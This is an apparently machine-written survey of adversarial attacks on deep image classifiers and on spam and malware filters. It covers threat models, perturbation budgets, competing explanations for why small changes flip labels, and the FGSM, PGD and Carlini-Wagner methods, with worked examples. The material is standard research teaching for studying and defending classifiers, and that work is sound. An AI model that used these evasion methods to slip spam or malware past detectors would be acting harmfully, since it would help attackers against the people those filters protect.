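# Adversarial attacks on deep classifiers, and the secondary models used to craft and detect them

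## Classifiers, attackers and the two kinds of error

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort email into spam and legitimate mail, files into malware and harmless software, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. A deep classifier uses a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic steps whose settings are learned from labelled examples. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a classifier make mistakes. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

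Ordinary machine learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble its training data. An adversary deliberately breaks that assumption. Spammers, for example, rewrite their messages to get past a particular filter, so an error rate that was accurate when measured can be badly wrong a month later.

### From an input to a label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1. The network passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and constants are the model's parameters,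 and training adjusts them until the outputs match the labels on most of the training examples.

At the end of the chain stands one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the logits for an input x are Z(x), and a function called softmax turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

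$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and lorry, and computes logits of 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph. Softmax turns these into about 84%, 11% and 4%. The label is the class with the largest value, here "cat". People usually read the outputs as probabilities, but training alone does not guarantee that labels given 84% are right 84% of the time.

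In the 3,072-dimensional input space, the images that the network labels "cat" are separated from those it labels "dog" by a decision boundary, a surface on which the two top logits are equal. An attacker who alters an input tries to move it across this boundary with a small change.

Many security systems need only two classes and a single score. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied two such filters, both far simpler than a deep network. Each word in a message adds a weight to a total, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message when the total passes a threshold that the operator can adjust.

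Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A false positive is a harmless input that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless inputs that it flags. A false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. Lowering a spam filter's threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail. A detection rate quoted on its own means little, since a filter that blocks everything catches all the spam. Lowd and Meek fixed the false positive rate at 10% before comparing filters, and attributed this high figure partly to users mislabelling their own mail. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, work dating from 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues fixed it at 0.5% for malware hidden in PDF files.

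An altered input that barely crosses the threshold stops working as soon as the operator shifts the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who keeps altering the input until its score is as low as the permitted changes allow.

### Missing the harmful, flagging the harmless

Most of the literature is about false negatives. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary can alter only malicious inputs and gains nothing when the classifier flags an innocent one. This describes a spammer well enough, but it leaves out anyone who benefits from a false alarm, such as a firm that wants a rival's newsletters to land in the spam folder or an intruder who wants the security staff busy elsewhere.

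The standard terms cover both aims, if a little awkwardly. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's history of the field, defines an integrity violation as an attack that evades detection without disrupting the system's normal operation, and an availability violation as one that disrupts the system for its legitimate users. A flood of false positives is an availability violation. A single false match against one chosen person fits better under the wider definition of an integrity violation from the US standards agency NIST (2025), which covers any interference that makes a system produce the predictions the attacker wants.

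The harm done by false positives depends on the application. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, the programmer Paul Graham argues that in spam filtering they are so much worse than false negatives that designers should treat them as a different kind of error. The harm also depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are harmful. When harmful inputs are rare, most of the alarms from even a very accurate detector are false.

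*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the classic example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, used for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

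Axelsson then considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each. The base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate must be 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. If instead its false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, or about 100 false alarms for every two true ones. Axelsson expects that nobody will bother to respond to alarms at that point.

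An attacker can exploit this by causing false alarms. At the 1-in-100,000 rate, the network has about one false alarm and two true ones a day. If an attacker can make another 97 harmless events a day look like intrusions, the share of alarms that are real falls from two thirds to 2%, even though the detector still catches everything it caught before. Axelsson mentions the old security advice that the best time to get round an electronic burglar alarm is during the working day, when the staff are used to false alarms.

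### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A claim that a classifier is robust has no definite meaning without a threat model.

Attacks are divided mainly by whether they happen during or after training. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. The result is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that the model misclassifies it, though a person would still put it in its original class. A poisoning attack changes the training data or labels. It can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require the attacker to have some control over both the training data and the later inputs.

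When a classifier has more than two classes, an attack can be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class, such as making a stop sign come out as a speed limit sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Some target classes are much easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for each attack on a randomly chosen wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for attacks on particular victims or samples, and call an attack that aims for a chosen class "error-specific".

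Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be labels alone or include confidence scores. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the network's architecture but not its weights.

NIST defends white-box access, which sounds like a generous assumption, as a way to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner go further and call it realistic. Earlier work had shown that an attacker who can only send queries can train a substitute, or surrogate model, attack the surrogate and transfer the results to the hidden model.

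A "black-box" attacker always knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for, and so has a fair idea of what kind of data it was trained on. The attacker also has to know roughly what the detector measures. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program does nothing against a detector that monitors programs as they run.

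### How large a change counts as small

If the attacker could change an input without limit, evasion would be trivial: replace the picture of the cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed under some measure of distance. Two measures dominate work on images. For an original image x and an altered image x′,

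$$L_\infty = \max_i |x_i - x'_i| \qquad\qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all the numbers. Some papers also use L0, which counts the altered pixels.

A common perturbation budget for a 32 by 32 colour image is an L-infinity distance of 8/255. Each of the image's 3,072 values may then change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the full range. If all of them change by the full 8 steps, which the budget allows, the L2 distance is about 1.74. If instead one value changes from 0 to 255 and the rest stay the same, the L2 distance is only 1, but the L-infinity distance is also 1, about 32 times the budget. So a defence that holds under one measure may well fail under the other.

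Even this small budget permits too many versions of a picture to check them all. Each value has up to 17 permitted settings, which gives roughly 10^3,780 permitted versions of one small picture.

These distances only roughly approximate how different two images look to people. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure captures perceived similarity perfectly. For example, shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can change pixel values at every sharp edge by more than an 8/255 budget allows, yet no viewer would notice.

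The budget takes other forms outside images. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, it is the number of keywords the attacker may add to the file. The attacker may not remove any, because removing an embedded object is likely to corrupt the PDF, whereas adding one is easy.

### The standard test sets

Three image datasets recur throughout the literature. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes. ImageNet, as researchers generally use it, has full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes.

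Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when someone attacks those images within a stated budget. The two can differ greatly. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could make the Inception v3 network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference of one brightness step.

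### From spam filters to deep networks

People have trained models to craft attacks on other models for about as long as the field has existed. Biggio and Roli date its start to 2004, with work on spam, and complain that newer papers date it from 2014, when results on deep networks became widely known. In early 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, told a conference at MIT about an experiment. According to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), which relayed the BBC's account, he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words added, then used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter that helped choose the best words to add.

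In the same year, Dalvi and colleagues formalized the attacker's problem. Their attacker, who knows the filter completely, looks for the changes that bring a message's score below the threshold with the least effort, and gives up if the effort outweighs the gain. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of complete knowledge and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it.

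Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on half a million Hotmail messages and measured how many "good words", those typical of legitimate mail, had to be added to get half of the blocked spam through. At most 150 words were enough without feedback from the filter, and 30 were enough when the attacker could try out test messages on it. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. The more accurate filter, which had 31% fewer false negatives on ordinary mail, also had more extreme weights. Its single most "legitimate" feature carried 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% in the other filter. An attacker still has to find that feature, but no one could tell from the filter's error rate on ordinary mail that it exists.

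Attacks of this period targeted simple classifiers, mostly linear ones, which add up weights. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues extended evasion to any classifier whose score changes smoothly with the input, including neural networks. Their attack follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF was almost always enough to get it past a linear classifier. An attacker who had never seen the real model, but had trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by that model, did only slightly worse. Small neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first because their scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary, which left the attack little gradient to follow. Their advantage shrank once the attack also favoured files that resembled legitimate ones.

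Those experiments made few changes, but the changes did not have to be invisible. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a deep network's answer, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the resulting images. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered copy that the network got wrong and that people could hardly tell from the original. In one set of ImageNet pictures, the average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps, and the network labelled the altered pictures "ostrich".

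Random noise is far less damaging than tailored changes. One MNIST network classified all of its training images correctly, but tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise nearly twice as large, at 0.1, caused no errors in that network, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Damaging changes are evidently very rare among small changes, which helps explain why ordinary testing had missed them.

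Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. When they enlarged the changes made for one network to an average of 0.1, the other network, which shared no training images with the first, misclassified 43% of the altered test images. Noise of the same size led to an error rate of 2.7%. The tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another is called transferability, and it makes attacks on a surrogate useful.

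## Why small changes can flip a learned classifier

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One early guess was that deep networks are too non-linear, with decision boundaries so irregular that small regions of wrong answers lie close to every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the networks are instead too close to linear.

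### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and η (eta) the attacker's change, the new score is

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

The attacker wants to make the last term as large as possible without changing any input by more than ε. The best way to do this is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then rises by ε × m × n.

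When a score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs with weights of size 0.1, changing one input by 0.01 shifts the score by 0.001. If every input is changed so that its shift has the same sign, the score moves by 1.0. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The aligned total grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the random one only in proportion to its square root, so the gap widens as inputs are added. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, the aligned change is nearly 400 times as effective. This fits the earlier finding of Szegedy and colleagues that networks tolerate random noise larger than the tailored changes that fool them.

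Most deep networks consist of parts that behave linearly over long stretches, because such parts are easier to train, though the networks are not linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attacked them in a single step, as if they were linear. They changed each pixel of MNIST digits by up to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, which left the digits readable. On a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adding random noise of the same size during training left the error rate on altered digits between 86% and 90%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel. A much less linear network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern, still got 55.4% wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%.

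Later work has challenged the claim of linearity. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the edges of those regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced these regions along straight lines and found more changes of slope in the direction of the attack than in random directions. It also found that an image and its adversarial copy lay in different regions, which rules out exact linearity between the two. A looser version of the claim survives, because the sum above requires only that the slopes mostly keep their sign. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) add in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that attacks which recompute the direction after every small step work better than attacks that take one large step, which would not happen if networks were linear.

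The sum also does not explain why training produces weights that point in directions meaningless to people. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed that the decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies close to the data. Another answer is that the directions are meaningful, even though people don't see the meaning.

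### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the fact that training rewards a classifier for accuracy and nothing else. It will use any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether that pattern is a pair of ears or a faint texture that no person would notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change δ (delta):

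$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the image slightly. On this account, adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, and they transfer between models because different models learn the same patterns.

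The main evidence comes from an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the labels looked wrong, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The new network must have learned something about real cats from the invisible changes that made the first network classify other pictures as cats.

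When the wrong labels are random, traces of visible features might still help the network a little. To rule this out, a second training set gave every class one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled "cat". A network that learned from visible features would label real dogs "cat" and score close to zero, but the trained network scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

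These results establish that non-robust features exist and that networks can learn from them, but not that every adversarial example uses them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, whose method makes changes that fool one network without changing the answers of other, identically trained networks. When Crawford and colleagues built the two mislabelled training sets from such changes, the trained networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. They call these adversarial examples "bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

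To find out how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues attacked a network and tested each successful adversarial example on four others that differed from it only in their random starting weights. They counted an example as a likely bug if the other networks' combined output shifted by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. By that measure, bugs made up 64% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The cut-off is arbitrary, and they think there is no sharp line between the two kinds. Still, at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, nearly all the successful attacks on this network changed something that other networks had also learned.

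Ilyas and colleagues tested whether removing non-robust features from the training data would make a classifier robust. They rebuilt the training images from the features of a robust network, one trained on attacked images, and ordinary training on the rebuilt set gave some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, this robustness held only for small changes. Robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255, against 3.7% for an ordinary network, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the robust network itself reached 61.6%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, took the shortfall as a sign that robust features alone do not make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues instead traced it to non-robust features that the new network had relearned from the rebuilt images. Robustness evidently depends on how a network processes its data as well as on what the data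 contain.

### Features that share directions

According to the superposition account, the weakness lies in how the network represents features. A layer with 20 units has only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent many more than 20 features if only a few occur in any one input. It does this by giving features directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. Networks learn to suppress small amounts of interference, which is enough for ordinary inputs.

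An attacker can make the interference large by slightly activating many features that overlap with a target feature. If the overlaps are ε₁, ε₂ and so on (ε here is an overlap, not a perturbation budget), activating each overlapping feature by a small amount δᵢ moves the target by the sum of the products δᵢεᵢ. This is the linear argument again, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension in very small networks, but they hesitated to extend the claim to real ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the idea further with a toy network trained to reconstruct 100 features after squeezing them through 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the network easier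 to attack, except for one dip in vulnerability where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the toy networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition, so in this setting changing either superposition or vulnerability changes the other.

The evidence for real networks is indirect because nobody can yet control their superposition or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express the first one's internal activity as a small number of active features. The autoencoder was more accurate for robust versions of the image classifier ResNet18, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than clean ones. At the last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under a many-step attack, but only to 128 under a single-step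 attack.

Other groups have since reached mixed results. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) draws the same link, using toy models and public datasets. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction that training on attacked images always reduces superposition and found it false. The number of features that the networks effectively used rose by up to 100% on two-class tasks but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained many. The two groups used different data and different proxies for superposition, so differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. But Bereska and colleagues' results contradict the simple rule that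 less superposition means more robustness.

### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues study which inputs a network assigns to a class rather than the network's internal workings. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. For "cat", this includes photographs of cats and any other image the network confidently labels "cat".

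To sample the set, they start from an image of noise, with every pixel value chosen at random between 0 and 1. They compute which small change raises the log-probability of "cat" fastest, make that change, and reset any value below 0 or above 1. They repeat this until the probability passes the threshold, then keep the image and start again from new noise, up to a million times.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ (lambda) of the samples along their principal directions:

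$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 3,072 if it is spread equally over 3,072 directions. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary, non-robust CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially many images to each class that people would not put there. They call this exponential misalignment.

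Strictly speaking, any such set has the full 3,072 dimensions, since a tiny change to any pixel leaves the network's confidence above the threshold. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread. The comparison also uses photographs to represent everything a person would call a cat, which would include drawings and badly blurred pictures.

If a set spreads in nearly every direction, any given image should lie close to it. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a toy case, an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. If the ellipsoid's centre and the starting image are both random points in the unit cube, the expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is

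$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 in each direction. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid is flat, the whole of that difference remains, which gives the first term. In the other d directions the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. The first term is exact, while the second treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

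For CIFAR-10, the first term is about 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. In a simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for those that filled the space. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, roughly four times the largest L2 change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The toy model therefore predicts the trend but doesn't explain why real adversarial changes are so small.

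The test on real networks used 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its classes spread over. Even the most robust had a participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, of about 250, far above that of the photographs. The squared distance from random noise to a class fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional classes towards zero for the highest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern. ImageNet classifiers showed the same trends.

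This evidence is correlational. Nobody had trained the 18 networks to have low-dimensional classes, so the trend was not built in, but whatever made some of them robust may have reduced the dimension as a side effect. The distance and dimension measurements are also partly linked. The starting noise already spreads over essentially all 3,072 dimensions, and the samples keep that spread if the search barely has to move them, so a short distance and a high participation ratio tend to go together. Only the ellipsoid calculation derives distance from dimension, and it assumes that classes are randomly placed ellipsoids, which is not true of real classes.

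### Nonsense images with confident labels

Most of the images that Salvatore and colleagues sampled look like noise to a person. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had found such images more than a decade earlier using only the network's confidence scores. Their program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. In each round, it picked an image at random, changed it randomly and saved the result for any class whose score it raised. Within 50 rounds, it had produced images for every digit that look nothing like digits but that an MNIST network labelled as the intended digit with 99.99% confidence.

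ImageNet was harder for the program. When it altered pixels one by one, the median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. When it altered a formula that generates regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people matched machines' labels to some adversarial images well above chance, so not all of these images are nonsense to people.

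A network can confidently label random noise, without any search for inputs that fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network, and it gave more than 98% of them a digit label with over 50% confidence. Its average confidence in those labels was 93%. Of the labels, 45% were "5" and none were "8". With a CIFAR-10 network, changing the noise by one step along the gradient produced a chosen label about three times in four.

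These are false positives, and the design of the classifier makes them easy to produce. Softmax divides 100% among the known classes, with no option for "none of these". Training sets the boundaries between classes where there are examples, but the regions on either side extend far beyond those examples. In a roughly linear network, the logits also tend to grow as an input moves away from the training data. In the earlier example with cat, dog and lorry, tripling the logits raises the confidence in "cat" from 84% to 99.7%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a less linear network that responds only near its stored patterns, and it gave none of the noise images a confident label.

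An attacker who wants a false alarm thus has far more inputs to choose from than one who must disguise a particular input. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a face or voice recognition system that accepts what looks or sounds like static to anyone nearby. Adding a "fooling image" class to the training data worked poorly on MNIST, where new images still fooled the network after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the network's median confidence in new fooling images from 88% to 12%, perhaps because the generated patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

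### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these accounts answer different questions and can be true together. The linear argument explains how a large change can result from many tiny ones. Non-robust features explain why training gives weight to directions that people cannot see, and superposition describes how a network might store those features so that they interfere. Any of these could produce a class that spreads over nearly all of image space. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment, with the invisible changes carrying interfering combinations of features that are useful on real images.

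The accounts conflict over the main cause. If it is superposition, a network with enough dimensions to give every feature its own direction should be hard to attack. If it is non-robust features in the data, that network would still rely on them and remain easy to attack. Settling this requires a way to change superposition in a real network without changing the data or training, which Gorton and Lewis say does not exist.

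The geometric account still needs a similar experiment, which would train networks to have lower-dimensional classes without showing them any attacked images and test whether robust accuracy rises. If it does not, high dimension is a symptom of vulnerability to attack rather than a cause.

Another approach is to vary the size of the images, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) did with image sets designed to isolate the effect of resolution. On one set, the average squared change needed to fool a network fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The linear argument predicts such a fall, but so do accounts based on high-dimensional geometry in general. The paper does not establish whether the cause is the geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

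## Computing an attack from the model's gradients

Training adjusts a network's weights by calculating how the error changes with each one. A white-box attacker can use the same method to calculate how the error changes with each input value. The resulting gradient contains one such rate for each input value.

### One step

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is zero at 100% and grows as the probability falls. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every input value by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

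$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here L is the loss, θ (theta) the model's parameters, y the correct label and ∇ₓL the gradient. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

A logistic classifier is small enough to attack by hand. It adds up weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, to get a score s, then turns the score into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the two-class version of softmax. With weights (2, −1, 3), a bias of −0.9 and the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), the score is

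$$s = 2(0.5) - 1(0.5) + 3(0.2) - 0.9 = 0.2$$

which gives a probability of 0.55. The classifier puts the input in the positive class, and suppose that this is correct. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.55) times the weights, or about (−0.90, 0.45, −1.35), so its signs are the reverse of the weights' signs. With a budget of 0.1, the attack lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second, giving (0.4, 0.6, 0.1). The score becomes 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.4, the probability drops to 0.40 and the label flips.

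The score fell by 0.6, which is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3), the most the budget allows. FGSM is therefore exact for a logistic classifier. For a deep network it is only an approximation, but it needs just one gradient. In a CIFAR-10 test by Goodfellow and colleagues, changing each value by about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values made a network misclassify 87% of the images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

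### Many small steps

The gradient at the original image describes the network only near that image. Suppose an attacker can change two inputs by amounts a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the score for the correct class is

$$s = 1 - 0.5a - 0.1b + ab$$

with an error whenever s is below zero. At the start, raising either input lowers the score, so a single full step raises both by 1. The score then goes up to 1.4, because the last term has taken over. An attacker who moves in steps of 0.25 does better. The first step raises both inputs to 0.25, where the slope for b has changed from −0.1 to +0.15. From then on the attack lowers b while it goes on raising a, and after six steps it reaches a = 1 and b = −1, where the score is −0.4.

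Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies this idea to a network:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step has size α (alpha) and uses a newly computed gradient. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its limit, as when *a* stayed at 1 during the last two steps of the example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point within the budget and can repeat the attack from several random points. They also use PGD to train networks.

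Repeated steps matter most when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner compared single-step and repeated-step attacks on an ImageNet network. A single step could always produce some wrong label. When they chose the target label at random, though, a single step produced it for only 2% of images, even when they searched for the best step size, while repeated steps produced it for 99%.

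The choice of attack also affects how robust a network appears. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, then attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

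PGD can still stop at a local maximum of the loss. To test how much this weakens the attack, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out rare points with a far higher loss.

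Researchers have since refined the steps. Auto-PGD adjusts the step size as it runs, and other work changes how the attack distributes its changes across the image. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) limits both the total change to an image and the change to each value, and adds a reward for changing the pixels to which the network is most sensitive. Across ten robust classifiers, this raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of three standard attacks adapted to the same limits. A more specialised attack was stronger in a separate comparison.

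### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes a budget and looks for the largest loss within it. The attack by Carlini and Wagner instead looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen target label t. A search that follows gradients cannot work with the label directly, since a label jumps from one class to the next with nothing in between. Carlini and Wagner replace that requirement with a penalty f and minimise

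$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the squared L2 distance. The penalty compares the target's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. For the photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for lorry, the penalty for the target "dog" starts at 2 and reaches zero when the dog logit equals the highest of the others.

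The confidence margin κ determines how far the attack goes beyond that point. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling when dog's logit equals the runner-up's, so the result barely crosses the decision boundary. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until dog's logit is 5 higher, which makes dog about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. A larger margin requires a larger change to the image, but the result is more likely to fool other models. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at κ = 20.

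The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the whole search for a series of values of c, narrowing the range each time. They also need every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, so they write the altered image as

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

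and search over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid image. At the end they round each pixel to a whole brightness step.

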